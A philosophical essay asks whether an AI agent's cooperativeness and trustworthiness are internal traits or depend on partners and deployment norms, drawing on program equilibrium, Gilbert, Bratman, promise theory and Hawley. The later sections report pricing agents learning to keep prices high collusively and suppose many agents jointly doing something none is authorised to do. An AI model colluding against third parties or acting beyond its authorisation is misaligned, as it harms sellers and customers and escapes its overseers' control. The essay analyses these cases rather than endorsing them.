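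Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that could cooperate without being identical. Their FairBot looks for a proof, in formal arithmetic, that its partner will cooperate with it, and cooperates if and only if there is one. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on the other's, which seems circular. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this circularity. It says that if a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S.

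If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" had a proof, each FairBot would have a proof that its partner cooperates, so each would cooperate and the statement would be true. The formal system can prove this implication from the two programs' definitions, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both FairBots cooperate. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the same derivation and treats the stability of the arrangement as a further question. Switching to a program that defects doesn't help a player. If the formal system proves only truths, it contains no proof that the new program cooperates, so FairBot defects and the player gets 1 instead of 3.

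FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. More generally, Barasz and colleagues prove that FairBot belongs to a family of programs whose moves depend only on how the partner behaves, not on how its code is written. CliqueBot does not belong to this family, because it can treat two programs differently when their text differs, even if they behave the same. FairBot therefore responds to something more like its partner's dispositions, and seems closer to what people mean by a cooperative agent.

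But such programs are hard to rank without specifying their partners. FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, which Barasz and colleagues regard as a waste. Their PrudentBot also requires proof that its partner would defect against a program that always defects, so it cooperates with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate. No program can do best against every partner, because for any program, someone can write a partner that defects against it and cooperates with all others.

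### One program in two populations

Suppose a firm sends CliqueBot into a market where 90% of its partners are exact copies of it, and all other programs defect against it. CliqueBot and a copy get a joint payoff of 3 + 3 = 6, while CliqueBot and any other program get 1 + 1 = 2. The expected joint payoff is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6. In a market where only 10% of its partners are copies, the same code has an expected joint payoff of 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.4.

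If the rest of each market is made up of FairBots, even the ranking of the two programs changes. CliqueBot defects against FairBot because their code differs, and FairBot defects too because it finds no proof that CliqueBot will cooperate.

| Partners in the market | Expected joint payoff with CliqueBot | Expected joint payoff with FairBot |
|---|---|---|
| 90% CliqueBots, 10% FairBots | 5.6 | 2.4 |
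| 10% CliqueBots, 90% FairBots | 2.4 | 5.6 |

If being cooperative means producing high joint payoffs with the partners one actually has, then CliqueBot is more cooperative than FairBot in one market and less cooperative in the other. Two identical copies of CliqueBot, one in each market, would differ in how cooperative they are, so cooperativeness would be an extrinsic property.

Something similar happens outside logic. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with either a human or a bot. The experimenters told some participants the truth about their partner and misled others. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but the same software lost this advantage when people were told they were playing with a bot. This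 isn't a perfect duplicate test, because a bot that reacts to its partner will also have made different moves over many rounds. Still, it suggests that a relational definition has to include what partners believe, since the game's payoffs didn't depend on who was playing.

Defenders of the internal view can reply that CliqueBot follows the rule "cooperate if and only if the partner's code is identical to mine" in both markets, as would a duplicate moved from one to the other. They identify the disposition with this rule and treat the score as the result of applying it to a particular set of partners. Similarly, a salesman whose firm moves him to a town where few people want to buy may sell less, but he doesn't become less persuasive.

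This reply also covers definitions that mention a wide range of partners, because mentioning partners doesn't make a property extrinsic. Suppose an evaluator tests CliqueBot in both markets and gets an average score of 4.0. Every copy of CliqueBot has that score, wherever it runs, because the score depends on the evaluator's list of partners and not on the copy's own partners. The resident and visitor scenarios in Smith and colleagues' contest work in much the same way. A trait defined over a fixed list of *possible* partners can therefore pass the duplicate test.

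Choosing the list is again the difficulty. FairBot also averages 4.0 over the two markets, so this evaluator would report a tie. Another evaluator who expected agents to meet mostly FairBots would give the second market more weight and rank FairBot higher. Averaging over all possible programs doesn't help, since someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each program.

### Dispositions that depend on surroundings

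The reply assumes that an agent's dispositions are internal to it. McKitrick argued against this assumption in her doctoral thesis, *The metaphysics of dispositions*, and again in 2003. Her example of vulnerability applies easily to duplicates. A town behind a flood wall is less vulnerable than an exact duplicate on an open bank. If she is right, duplicates can differ in their dispositions.

A relational account of the cooperative trait could then use dispositions too. Tending to reach agreement with the partners around it would be a real disposition, which CliqueBot has among its copies and lacks among strangers. Defenders of the relational and internal accounts would disagree about which disposition "cooperative" names.

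Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, gives three reasons for preferring his own definition to McKitrick's. He thinks it is simpler, and that it fits both Lewis's account of internal and extrinsic properties and McKitrick's own, while hers does not. He also appeals to the intuition that an object keeps its dispositions even in a world that contains nothing else. This intuition is strong for fragility, since a glass alone in the universe would still seem fragile. It is weaker for vulnerability, because it's odd to call a town vulnerable if there is no river, no enemy and no weather. Being cooperative seems to fall between these cases, so the intuition does little to settle whether it is an internal property.

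Another possibility avoids extrinsic dispositions altogether. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis takes up C. B. Martin's point that dispositions can come in pairs, where two things are each disposed to respond to the other's presence and they give the response jointly. Two FairBots fit this description well. Each has its own rule, which a duplicate would share, and they produce mutual cooperation together. On this account all the dispositions are internal, but cooperating is still relational because it takes two agents.

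Both views have drawbacks. If a relational theorist says that being cooperative is an extrinsic disposition, then an agent can stop being cooperative because a firm it has never dealt with replaced its own software. A laboratory that certified the agent last year would have to check the market again, even if nobody had changed the agent. Saying that an agent cooperated because it is cooperative would also be less informative, since being cooperative already includes having partners of a kind it cooperates with.

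An internal theorist has to decide whether CliqueBot, which cooperates only with copies of itself, is cooperative. It defects against every stranger, and nothing is masking a disposition to cooperate with them, as packing material masks the fragility of a glass. Either label is awkward, because CliqueBot would always defect if it met only strangers and always cooperate if it met only copies. The best answer is that it is cooperative *towards copies*, which is accurate but replaces the plain word "cooperative" with a term that names a class of partners.

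### Whose payoffs count

Supporters of the norm-based view object that somebody has to decide which move to call "cooperate" and whose welfare to count, and that this decision reintroduces norms. Smith and colleagues use prior knowledge of what counts as cooperative to classify strategies. This avoids comparing one agent's welfare with another's, and it is a reasonable way to run a contest. But that knowledge presumably comes from human practice, which is full of norms. Workers who hold out together for better pay, for instance, may be cooperating with each other while refusing to cooperate with their employer.

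A relational theorist would instead like the payoffs to determine which move counts as cooperating. The table below shows the Prisoner's Dilemma from above with players named A and B, whose moves are now called 1 (formerly "cooperate") and 2 (formerly "defect").

| Moves of A and B | Payoffs to A and B | Sum | Lower payoff | Sum if A's payoffs are ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 3, 3 | 6 | 3 | 33 |
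| 1 and 2 | 0, 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 and 1 | 5, 0 | 5 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 and 2 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 |

If joint welfare is the sum of the payoffs, the best outcome is for both players to choose move 1. But exploitation (5) also has a much higher sum than mutual defection (2), so an agent that lets everyone exploit it would score well. If joint welfare is what the worse-off player gets, mutual defection is better than exploitation. The payoffs don't determine which measure to use. The sum also requires both players' payoffs to be on a common scale. Multiplying A's payoffs by ten doesn't change what A prefers or how A should play, but the highest sum now comes from A exploiting B.

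Mutual gain is a better criterion for cooperation. The outcome in which both players choose move 1 is the only one they both prefer to the outcome in which both choose move 2. No rescaling of the payoffs changes this. So once we know who the players are and take both choosing move 2 as the point of comparison, we can identify mutual cooperation from the payoffs, without appealing to any rule or role.

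In other games, the payoffs alone don't determine what counts as cooperating. Suppose a seller would accept anything over £10 for a part and a buyer would pay anything under £20. Both would be better off with a deal at either £11 or £19 than with no deal. But the payoffs don't determine how much of the gain a cooperative buyer would leave to the seller, or whether a buyer who holds out for £11 is being uncooperative. People usually settle this by appealing to fairness or the going rate, and both of these look like norms.

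A payoff table can have the form of a Prisoner's Dilemma even when one of its "players" isn't a partner, as an example from Barasz and colleagues shows. You have a cold and are deciding whether to go out, where you may infect your friends. The virus could mutate and make you so ill that you had to go to hospital, where it might cause an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, you are in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a virus that always cooperates. Nobody thinks you should go out and spread the virus because it cooperates. Barasz and colleagues use the case to defend taking advantage of unconditional cooperators.

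The relational theorist can exclude the virus without a norm. Barasz and colleagues remark that one might negotiate with the virus if it could predict what its host would do and mutate accordingly. This suggests that a partner is something whose behaviour depends on what it expects of you. Such dependence is a fact about the two parties rather than a norm, and it resembles the mutual responsiveness that Bratman requires of people who act together. But it only identifies the partners. Many people whose welfare might count, such as a firm's future customers, can't respond to the agent, and the test doesn't determine whether to count them.

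Dafoe and colleagues say that improving joint welfare is a relatively well-defined problem "for any given situation and set of agents". Their definition therefore takes the set of agents as given. They distinguish an individual perspective, where the aim is to achieve one agent's goals among other agents, from a planner's perspective, where the aim is the welfare of a whole population. *Welfare Diplomacy* uses "globally cooperative" to exclude deals that some players make at others' expense, including collusion. The Cooperative AI Foundation aims at "the benefit of all" and says that this means taking different perspectives and values into account. Its course for newcomers says that most people would prefer an assistant that protects their own interests to one that always puts the common good first.

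AI agents raise a further problem, because it isn't obvious that a purchasing agent has any welfare of its own. The payoffs listed for it are those of the manufacturer it buys for, because it acts on the manufacturer's behalf. If it does so because of a mandate, then a deployment norm helps determine the payoffs before anyone calculates a joint payoff. A relational theorist might answer that we can tell whom the agent acts for by seeing whose profits its behaviour tends to raise. This works in ordinary cases, but an incompetent agent that keeps losing the manufacturer money is still the manufacturer's agent.

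The most promising defence of the relational view is to make the group part of the relation. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the track, and neither statement depends on a norm. Similarly, an agent might cooperate relative to one group but not another. We can then judge the two copies of the purchasing agent clearly. If we count only the two firms that exchange forecasts, both copies cooperate, as long as the exchange leaves both firms better off. If we also count the seller in the auction, the second copy may not be cooperating, because the bidders may gain at the seller's expense.

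Somebody still has to choose the group, but that choice is not in itself a deployment norm. An economist can calculate both verdicts without endorsing either. The norm-based view requires the stronger claim that when people call an agent "cooperative" without saying relative to whom, they rely on the rules of the setting to specify the group.

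## The view that cooperating depends on the norms of the deployment

To support the norm-based view, one has to show that obligations or rules are part of what cooperating is, not just that people who cooperate usually have obligations to each other. Margaret Gilbert made the best-known argument for a claim of this kind in *Walking Together* (1990), where she argues that two people can't go for a walk together without owing each other something.

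### What people on a walk owe each other

Sue Jones is out walking alone when Jack Smith begins to walk a foot away from her. They aren't yet walking together. Gilbert thinks they still wouldn't be if each wanted to go on walking beside the other but neither knew that the other wanted this. She thinks the same is true even if both wishes are out in the open, so that each knows what the other wants and knows that the other knows it. To explain why, she asks what happens when Jack absent-mindedly draws ahead.

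If Jack and Sue are walking together and he gets ahead, she is entitled to rebuke him and call for him to slow down, and he is obliged to notice the gap and do something about it. Gilbert uses this as a test for any definition of walking together. A definition is incomplete if two people could meet its conditions and still deny that they owe each other anything. A definition based on openly shared wishes fails this test, because Sue might want to call out but feel that she has no right to interfere with a man who merely happens to want what she wants.

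Gilbert doubts that morality or prudence could supply the obligation. Jack might think he has a moral duty to keep level because it would make them both happier, but he might not, and people with no concept of moral duty could presumably still go for walks together. Prudence gives Jack a reason to watch the gap, since he enjoys Sue's company, but acting against his own interests wouldn't by itself give her a right to complain. Suppose Jack and Sue solemnly told each other their goals and said they would call out if the other got ahead. Each could then predict what the other would do, but neither would be obliged to do it.

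Gilbert argues that Jack and Sue need a joint commitment. When Jack asks if he may join Sue and she says she would like some company, each openly expresses willingness to accept the goal together with the other. They then form what Gilbert calls a plural subject, a set of people committed to pursuing a goal as a single person would. Unlike an exchange of promises, where one side may be bound before the other, a joint commitment binds everyone at once. It begins when all of them have expressed willingness, and after that no one can release himself alone.

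Gilbert's later lecture *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* defines the idea this way. People act together if and only if they are jointly committed to endorse a goal as a body and each acts in light of that commitment in order to promote the goal. The lecture also explains the right to rebuke. Because the parties made the commitment together, each can demand that the other conform to it. A bystander who sees one of them stop halfway has no standing to make that demand.

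The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that Gilbert's conditions are too strong because they don't let anyone withdraw from a joint activity unilaterally. Gilbert's partial answer is that Patty can stop whenever she likes if she and Fred understand that they are walking up Fifth Avenue together only for as long as it suits them both. But without such an understanding, Gilbert still requires anyone who wants to withdraw to get the others' agreement.

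On Gilbert's account, duplicates can also differ in what their partners owe them. Suppose two copies of the purchasing agent have identical records in memory of another firm's agent accepting a joint plan. One record is accurate, but a network fault produced the other. Only the manufacturer that runs the copy with the accurate record can complain if the partner doesn't do its part.

This doesn't yet establish the norm-based view, because the norms in Gilbert's account come from the partners themselves. A deployment norm, such as an auction rule, often exists before the partners meet, and they may work together to break it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Joint Commitment*, a review of one of Gilbert's books, notes that two people's joint action can violate a third person's legal rights. Gilbert accepts that people who do wrong together owe each other their parts, but only in the sense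 that each has the standing to demand that the others perform, even if nobody ought to make or obey such a demand. So on her account, two bidders who agree to rig an auction are acting together, just as two people on a walk are.

### Bratman's reply

Michael Bratman, who explains cooperation in terms of individual intentions, answered Gilbert in a published debate. In *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, he distinguishes what acting together is from what people who act together normally owe each other. He thinks Gilbert makes these obligations part of what acting together is. He agrees that people who act together often have obligations to each other, but thinks anyone who claims such an obligation in a particular case must defend a norm that creates it.

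Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, describes how people can continue to act together without such obligations. Two people intend to travel to Boston together, and each will keep that intention only as long as the other does. This may be because the trip would be no fun alone, because each needs the other's help to board the plane, or because they have exchanged promises, which Bratman regards as a special case. He offers his conditions as sufficient for acting together and leaves open whether they are necessary. Sufficiency is enough to answer Gilbert, because if two travellers can meet the conditions while owing each other nothing, then acting together doesn't require obligation.

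Bratman also asks what norm could create the obligation when the activity is immoral, or trivial, such as walking together briefly. Gilbert can reply that the obligations of joint commitment aren't moral ones. But then we have to accept a kind of obligation that exists whenever people have openly joined forces, whatever their purpose.

Gilbert and Bratman disagree most sharply about insincere agreements. Suppose Marta and José agree to walk to the bank, but she secretly plans to start a quarrel halfway, and he plans to complain about his knee. Gilbert holds that getting to the bank is still their collective goal, since a joint commitment needn't match anyone's private aims. Bratman replies that neither intends that they walk to the bank, so their intentions would explain why the walk breaks down but not how people manage to walk together. Any obligation they have may give each grounds to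 criticise the other, but it doesn't explain what they do in the way an intention does.

Bratman seems to be right about explanation. A supplier that wants to predict whether a purchasing agent will keep sending forecasts should ask what the agent intends and what would change its plans. But a supplier that wants to know whether it is entitled to complain when the forecasts stop needs to know what the two firms agreed. The word "cooperating" comes up in both questions, which may be why Bratman and Gilbert can each find examples that fit. Neither account gives the internal view much support. Bratman remarks that he and Gilbert both require practical connections between the participants, which Searle's we-intentions leave out.

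Some joint acts require rules from outside the group. Brian Epstein argues, as the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, that the grounds of some group actions include conditions other than relations among the members. For example, a committee may be able to act only if a sergeant at arms, who isn't a member, has convened it. If nobody had convened them, the same people could meet with the same intentions and pass nothing. This supports the norm-based view for acts such as passing a motion, but not for cooperation in general, since two people can carry a sofa upstairs without anyone convening them.

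### How relationships set different standards

Some psychologists and philosophers give the norms of the setting a larger role. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) ask what people expect of an AI system in a social role, such as tutor, assistant or companion. They begin with a model of human relationships that has four cooperative functions. Each function helps two people solve a coordination problem, and a society's norms call for it in some relationships and discourage it in others.

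| Function | Problem it helps to solve | Relationship in which people expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Securing people's welfare by giving help when they need it, without expecting a return | Parent and child |
| Transaction | Exchanging benefits fairly over repeated dealings, without exploitation | Customer and seller |
| Hierarchy | Coordinating people with unequal authority, without domination | Boss and employee |
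| Mating | Finding and keeping a sexual partner, and perhaps raising children | Romantic partners |

Most relationships combine several functions to different degrees. *The Need for an Empirical Research Program Regarding Human–AI Relational Norms* (Reinecke, Earp and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which a representative sample of Americans judged that siblings should show strong care and little transaction or hierarchy, and that mating between them was strongly out of place. Participants expected less care and more transaction and hierarchy between a boss and an employee.

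On this model, people may judge the same act cooperative in one relationship and uncooperative in another. They condemn a parent who could easily feed a hungry child and doesn't, but they are much less harsh on a restaurant owner who doesn't feed someone who can't pay. Earp and colleagues also describe a user who tells a chatbot that he is lonely and depressed. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss his personal life and suggests that he look for help elsewhere. This reply looks like a fault if the chatbot's role is to screen people for mental health problems, but like a sensible limit if it is a maths tutor. If a company put the same chatbot, with the same prompt, on a wellness site and a tutoring site, the two copies would be identical and give the same reply, but only the one on the tutoring site would be doing what its role requires.

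It is less clear that this shows anything about the definition of cooperation. The norms that people reported for each type of relationship predicted other participants' moral judgements of acts within it better than genetic relatedness, social closeness or interdependence did. For example, participants thought it worse to refuse a reasonable order in relationships with stronger norms of hierarchy. But someone can think it wrong for an employee to refuse an order without thinking that authority is part of what "cooperation" means. Earp and colleagues also claim that what counts as cooperative often depends on the relationship. This is plausible, but moral judgements support it only indirectly.

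The evidence also comes from relationships between humans, and it may not carry over to AI agents. Norms of care require friends to meet each other's needs, but on most current theories an AI system has no needs. Reinecke and colleagues propose to test this by asking people to rate how far each function should apply to a human and to an AI in a given role. A second group would then judge short stories, such as one in which an AI companion teases a user who says he is sad. If the ratings predict the judgements, people apply norms of this kind to AI systems.

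Earp and colleagues stress that their model describes people's expectations without endorsing them. This distinction helps the norm-based view with the earlier difficulty that "cooperative" might be partly a term of praise. An anthropologist can report that a guest was uncooperative by the hosts' standards while thinking those standards absurd. Similarly, a definition can refer to a setting's norms as facts about what people there expect of one another, and people can use the word without approving of those norms.

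### Cooperation built from promises

Promise theory, which dates from 2004, builds both cooperation and norms out of something simpler, promises. A promise here is only an intention that an agent has communicated, so even very simple software can make one. The theory's basic rule is that no agent can make a promise on behalf of another. It grew out of CFEngine, a program whose autonomous agents maintain computers in data centres. Burgess (2026) applies it to both people and AI agents in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*.

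Cooperation requires two promises. If one agent promises to offer *b*₁ and the other promises to accept *b*₂, only the overlap, *b*₁ ∩ *b*₂, can pass between them. Suppose the purchasing agent offers a supplier's agent its volumes, delivery dates and price limits, and the supplier's agent accepts volumes, delivery dates and product codes. Only the volumes and dates can pass. If the supplier's agent accepts nothing, nothing passes. Burgess concludes that the receiver always has the final say, which he calls the downstream principle. He contrasts this voluntary cooperation with an imposition, such as throwing a ball to someone without arranging it first.

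Cooperation in this sense is extrinsic, since two identical agents can make the same offer and only one of them may find an agent that accepts it. But it doesn't depend on norms, because Burgess holds that a promise implies no obligation. He even regards a contract as a collection of promises that all the parties approve, and thinks it a mistake to treat it as a trade of obligations they must fulfil. An agent whose supplier breaks a promise can find another supplier, but it can't demand delivery as Sue can demand that Jack slow down. Gilbert would therefore say that Burgess has described two agents making use of each other rather than acting together.

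Norms enter promise theory when agents promise to give up some of their freedom for the benefit of a group. Burgess points out that where trust is minimal, every agent must promise every other agent that it will play its part. With *n* agents this takes *n*(*n* − 1) promises, or 90 for a group of ten. Norms let people avoid most of this work by relying on conventions and leaving much unsaid. A group may also police its norms, through special guards or by having members report on one another.

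This is a useful way to design a system, because the designer has to specify what each agent offers and what each accepts. Auction rules are harder to fit into this approach. The manufacturer promised to obey those rules when it registered as a bidder, but its purchasing agent has never read them. If no agent can promise on another's behalf, the purchasing agent breaks no promise when it sends a forecast to a rival. Burgess allows that several agents can make up a larger one, so we could treat the manufacturer and its software as a single agent that broke its word. But the obvious reason to group them is that the software works under the manufacturer's mandate. That mandate is a deployment norm, and the software didn't have to promise anything to come under it.

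### The same forecast under three sets of rules

Invented figures help separate the effects of norms from those of payoffs. Both copies of the purchasing agent send the message that the manufacturer expects to need 12,000 components next quarter, and both receive a forecast in return. Under the supply contract, the exchange saves each firm £30,000 in surplus stock, at nobody else's expense.

In the auction, a seller offers two identical lots of 12,000 components, and the manufacturer and its rival are the only bidders. The two highest offers win, each winner pays what it offered, and the seller accepts nothing below £40,000 per lot. Suppose each firm needs one lot but fears that the other wants both, and would therefore offer £70,000. From the forecasts, each learns that the other needs only one, so both offer £40,000. Each firm saves £30,000, as it did under the contract, but the seller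 receives £80,000 instead of £140,000.

In a third setting, the same two firms bid in an auction for the same lots. The seller lets firms register as joint bidders and share their forecasts, and these two have registered.

| | Supply contract | Ordinary auction | Auction with joint bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast that the copy sends | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Gain to each of the two firms | £30,000 | £30,000 | £30,000 |
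| Loss to the seller, compared with separate bids | No seller involved | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| Rule about exchanging forecasts | Required | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Usual description | Joint planning | Collusion | Joint bidding |

The contract and the ordinary auction differ both in their rules and in what happens to a third party, so a relational theorist can explain the different verdicts by the seller's loss. That explanation doesn't work for the two auctions, because the payoffs, messages and agents' internal states are the same in both, yet only the exchange in the ordinary auction is collusion. A relational theorist could point out that the auctions differ in the seller's consent, which is a fact about one of the parties. But the consent matters because it changes what the bidders are allowed to do, so the definition of "collusion" has to mention norms.

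It doesn't follow that "cooperation" is such a word. In all three settings the two agents exchange information that their firms want, and both firms gain, so it is natural to say that the agents cooperate in all three. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use the word this way in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They describe collusion as a failure that can arise in competitive settings, such as markets, where "we do not want agents cooperating". On this usage, colluding agents do cooperate. Norms still affect how Hammond and colleagues classify failures, because the classification depends partly on how people intend the system to behave. The failure is conflict if people want agents with different goals to cooperate and they don't, and collusion if agents cooperate in a market where people don't want them to.

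Economists who study pricing software talk in much the same way. Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had simple programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The programs learned by trial and error and couldn't communicate, yet they came to keep prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the others punished it for a while and then gradually raised their prices again, which Calvano and colleagues describe as a return to cooperation. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on language models also arrived at high prices on their own. Seemingly harmless changes to the prompt's wording affected how high the prices went.

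If the prompt is part of the agent, the last finding suggests that a tendency to keep prices high is largely internal. But whether high prices amount to collusion depends on where the agents are deployed. Suppose a company owns two neighbouring shops and runs one such agent in each, and the agents learn not to undercut each other. Nobody would call this collusion, because one company owns both shops. If a rival bought one shop and kept its agent, the same behaviour would concern the competition authorities, even though neither agent had changed.

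Agents can also coordinate in ways that break the rules of their deployment. Suppose a company assigns hundreds of agents to separate tasks, and they act together on something none of them is authorised to do. It would be odd to deny that they are cooperating merely because they lack permission, since their coordination is a large part of what makes the case worrying. A definition of the act of cooperating that required compliance with deployment norms would therefore exclude some of the cases people most want to know about.

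### "Cooperates with B, against C"

A relational theorist, who already holds that an agent cooperates relative to a group, can describe both cases without mentioning a norm by always naming the partner. In the ordinary auction, the purchasing agent cooperates with the rival bidder against the seller. Under the contract, it cooperates with the other firm, and not against anyone.

This also resolves some apparent contradictions. In the story that gave the Prisoner's Dilemma its name, two suspects "cooperate" by keeping silent, but the detective who wants a confession would call them uncooperative. Both descriptions are correct, because the suspects are cooperating with each other and not with the detective.

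Naming the partner may also answer the claim that people rely on the rules of the setting whenever they call an agent "cooperative" without saying with whom. When a manager asks whether the purchasing agent is cooperative, she probably means with the firm's suppliers, and we know this because we know what the agent is for. Similarly, people say "it's raining" without naming a town, and nobody infers that the definition of rain has to mention towns. We may need to know the agent's role to understand the manager's question, even if that role isn't part of what cooperating is.

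The reply doesn't distinguish collusion from permitted joint bidding, since "with the rival, against the seller" describes both. A relational theorist can accept this and treat permission as a separate matter. The norms that determine what an agent's part is are harder to set aside. Suppose identical purchasing agents send two suppliers the same quarterly total, which is worth £5,000 to each supplier. One supplier's contract requires only the total, while the other's also requires weekly figures, which never arrive. The second supplier will say that the agent isn't cooperating properly, but the first has no grounds for complaint. Naming the partner and the benefit doesn't capture this difference, which comes from the contracts.

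If the relational theorist says that both agents cooperate and that one of them also breaches a contract, then an agent that does a tenth of what it agreed to do still counts as cooperating, provided that the tenth is of some use to its partner. To judge whether an agent has done its part, we need to know what its part was. Payoffs don't determine this, just as they don't determine how a buyer and a seller should split the gains from a deal. Two people on a walk can agree on it between themselves, as Sue and Jack do. Firms usually specify it in a contract that their AI agents may never have read, so for these agents the norm often comes from the deployment.

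This is the best case for the norm-based view, but it gives norms a limited role. They help determine whether an agent has cooperated as fully as its partner was entitled to expect. The agents in the ordinary auction cooperate in spite of the rules, so norms don't determine whether there was any cooperation at all.

### An agent that follows whatever norms hold

Someone who favours the internal view can try to account for the norms by defining a cooperative agent as one that tends to find out which norms apply where it is working and to follow them. This tendency is on Tilli's list of agent properties, and duplicates can share it while behaving differently under different norms. For example, one copy might send its forecast under the contract while the other stayed silent in the auction.

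The proposal has sensible implications for the two original copies. Neither looked at the firms' files, which contained the rules, before sending its forecast. If both could have looked, neither has the tendency, and the copy under the contract complied with its norms only by luck. Bratman says something similar about partners whose subplans happen to mesh. The manufacturer would then have reason to worry about both copies, including the one that has done nothing wrong.

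But an agent can have the tendency and still break a norm. Suppose two copies of an agent look up the rules of two auctions and read the same text, which allows bidders to share forecasts. In one auction, the seller banned the practice an hour ago and hasn't yet updated the published rules. Both copies send their forecasts, but only one breaks a rule. The defender can accept this, since she is defining the trait and has already conceded that the act depends on the surroundings.

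Conflicts between norms are a more serious problem. Members of a long-running cartel have their own norm of sharing forecasts, which they expect each other to follow, and they rebuke a member who stops. If Gilbert is right, they owe this to one another, in her sense of owing. But the auction rules forbid sharing forecasts. An agent designed to follow whatever norms hold would have no way to choose, so its designers have to rank the norms, perhaps with the law first, followed by the auction rules, the manufacturer's instructions and the expectations of other bidders.

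Once the designers have built a ranking into the agent, that ranking is an internal property that any duplicate would share. But an agent with the opposite ranking would follow norms just as reliably, and the cartel would find it very cooperative. To explain why a cooperative agent should have the first ranking, we have to say whose rules have authority over it, which depends on its position among people and firms. Burgess thinks it natural for humans to impose policy on machines, because people introduce machines to help them. That seems a good reason, but it depends on the purpose people have for the machines.

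An agent can also follow norms too readily. Burgess warns that a society which only enforces its norms can fossilise, and that its members need ways to start discussing changes. Suppose a supply contract contains a formula that makes both firms order more than they can use. A purchasing agent that applied the formula every quarter without comment would have the tendency this definition requires, but both firms would be better off with an agent that pointed out the mistake.

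## Whether trustworthiness means meeting the obligations of a role

Norms seem more central to trustworthiness than to cooperation. A supplier who asks whether a purchasing agent is trustworthy already has in mind something the agent ought to do, and wants to know whether it will do it.

### What commitment adds to reliability

Katherine Hawley developed this idea in *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014). Roughly, she holds that you trust someone to do something if you think she is committed to doing it and you rely on her to keep that commitment. You distrust her if you think she is committed but don't rely on her. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* quotes Hawley's definition, criticises her account and then repairs it.

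Hawley's attention to distrust explains why trust is more than reliance. If trust were only reliance, distrust would presumably be only a lack of reliance. But you probably don't rely on your friends to buy you champagne five days a week, and according to a University of St Andrews page about her work, it would be strange, or even cruel, to say that you therefore distrust them. This lack of reliance isn't distrust because your friends never committed to buying you champagne.

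One of Hawley's examples is close to a duplicate test. Two armed strangers meet in the Wild West, where there is an uneasy truce in town but everyone knows there are no rules in the desert. If one stranger spares the other in the desert, he doesn't show that he is trustworthy. If he shoots, he shows many vices, but not untrustworthiness, because he had no commitment to let the other man live. Suppose an exact duplicate of him meets someone in town, where the truce does create that commitment. The duplicates have the same dispositions, but on Hawley's account only the one in town can be trustworthy or untrustworthy about sparing lives. A defender of the internal view can correctly say that both men are equally ready to keep whatever commitments they have, but nobody can describe this readiness without mentioning commitments.

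Hawley understands commitment very broadly. It can be implicit, trivial or unwelcome, and it can come from a role or outside circumstances. This makes the concept easier to apply to software. A purchasing agent may never have promised anything, but the manufacturer may have given it a role in which suppliers are entitled to count on its forecasts.

*Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* objects that Hawley's definition wrongly counts some cases as distrust. Hilary knows that an online retailer has promised delivery by Christmas, and she is sure it would keep its word, but she buys from a local shop because she wants to support it. She recognises the retailer's commitment and doesn't rely on it, so by Hawley's definition she distrusts the retailer. The definition can be repaired by requiring that doubt about someone's reliability be the reason for not relying on them. This changes what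 the definition requires of the trustor, but not what it requires of the trustee's commitment.

### Goodwill, virtue and design

Other philosophers look for the extra factor in the trustee's character. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, describe two such accounts. On the goodwill account, which they associate with Annette Baier and Karen Jones, a trustworthy person differs from a merely reliable one in keeping her commitments out of goodwill towards whoever trusts her. Nancy Potter treats trustworthiness as a virtue, a character trait that disposes a person to respond appropriately to trust.

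On both accounts, trustworthiness differs from reliability because of something internal to the trustee. For example, a duplicate of a kind nurse would be just as kind on another ward. But neither account relies only on internal properties. The goodwill account also refers to commitments, and for Potter an appropriate response depends on the trustee's relationship to the person who trusts them.

Goodwill also seems unnecessary in many official dealings. A tax inspector, for example, can be trustworthy without wishing anyone well. *Political Trust Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) treats trust in officials as mainly a judgement about what commitments they have and whether they are fulfilling them, rather than whether they are motivated to serve our interests.

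Simion and Kelp object that the goodwill and virtue accounts are too human-centred. People ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and the answer can be yes or no even if the car has no will or character. This won't persuade someone who thinks that cars can be reliable but not trustworthy. The objection is also weaker against an AI agent that regularly gives weight to its partners' interests, since a functionalist might say that something in the agent plays the role of goodwill. But a supplier would then have to settle a question in the philosophy of mind before calling the agent trustworthy, although suppliers don't usually investigate their couriers' motives before trusting them.

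On Hawley's later account, in *How to Be Trustworthy* (2019), being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments, whatever one's motives, by taking on new ones carefully and keeping existing ones diligently. Simion and Kelp try extending this to AI by treating a system's design as the source of its commitments. They find that bad design then excuses too many of a system's failures. Suppose a cancer-diagnosing AI can't recognise the simplest tumours because its designers left that ability out. It does everything its design requires, so on this account it would be as trustworthy as a rival system that does recognise them.

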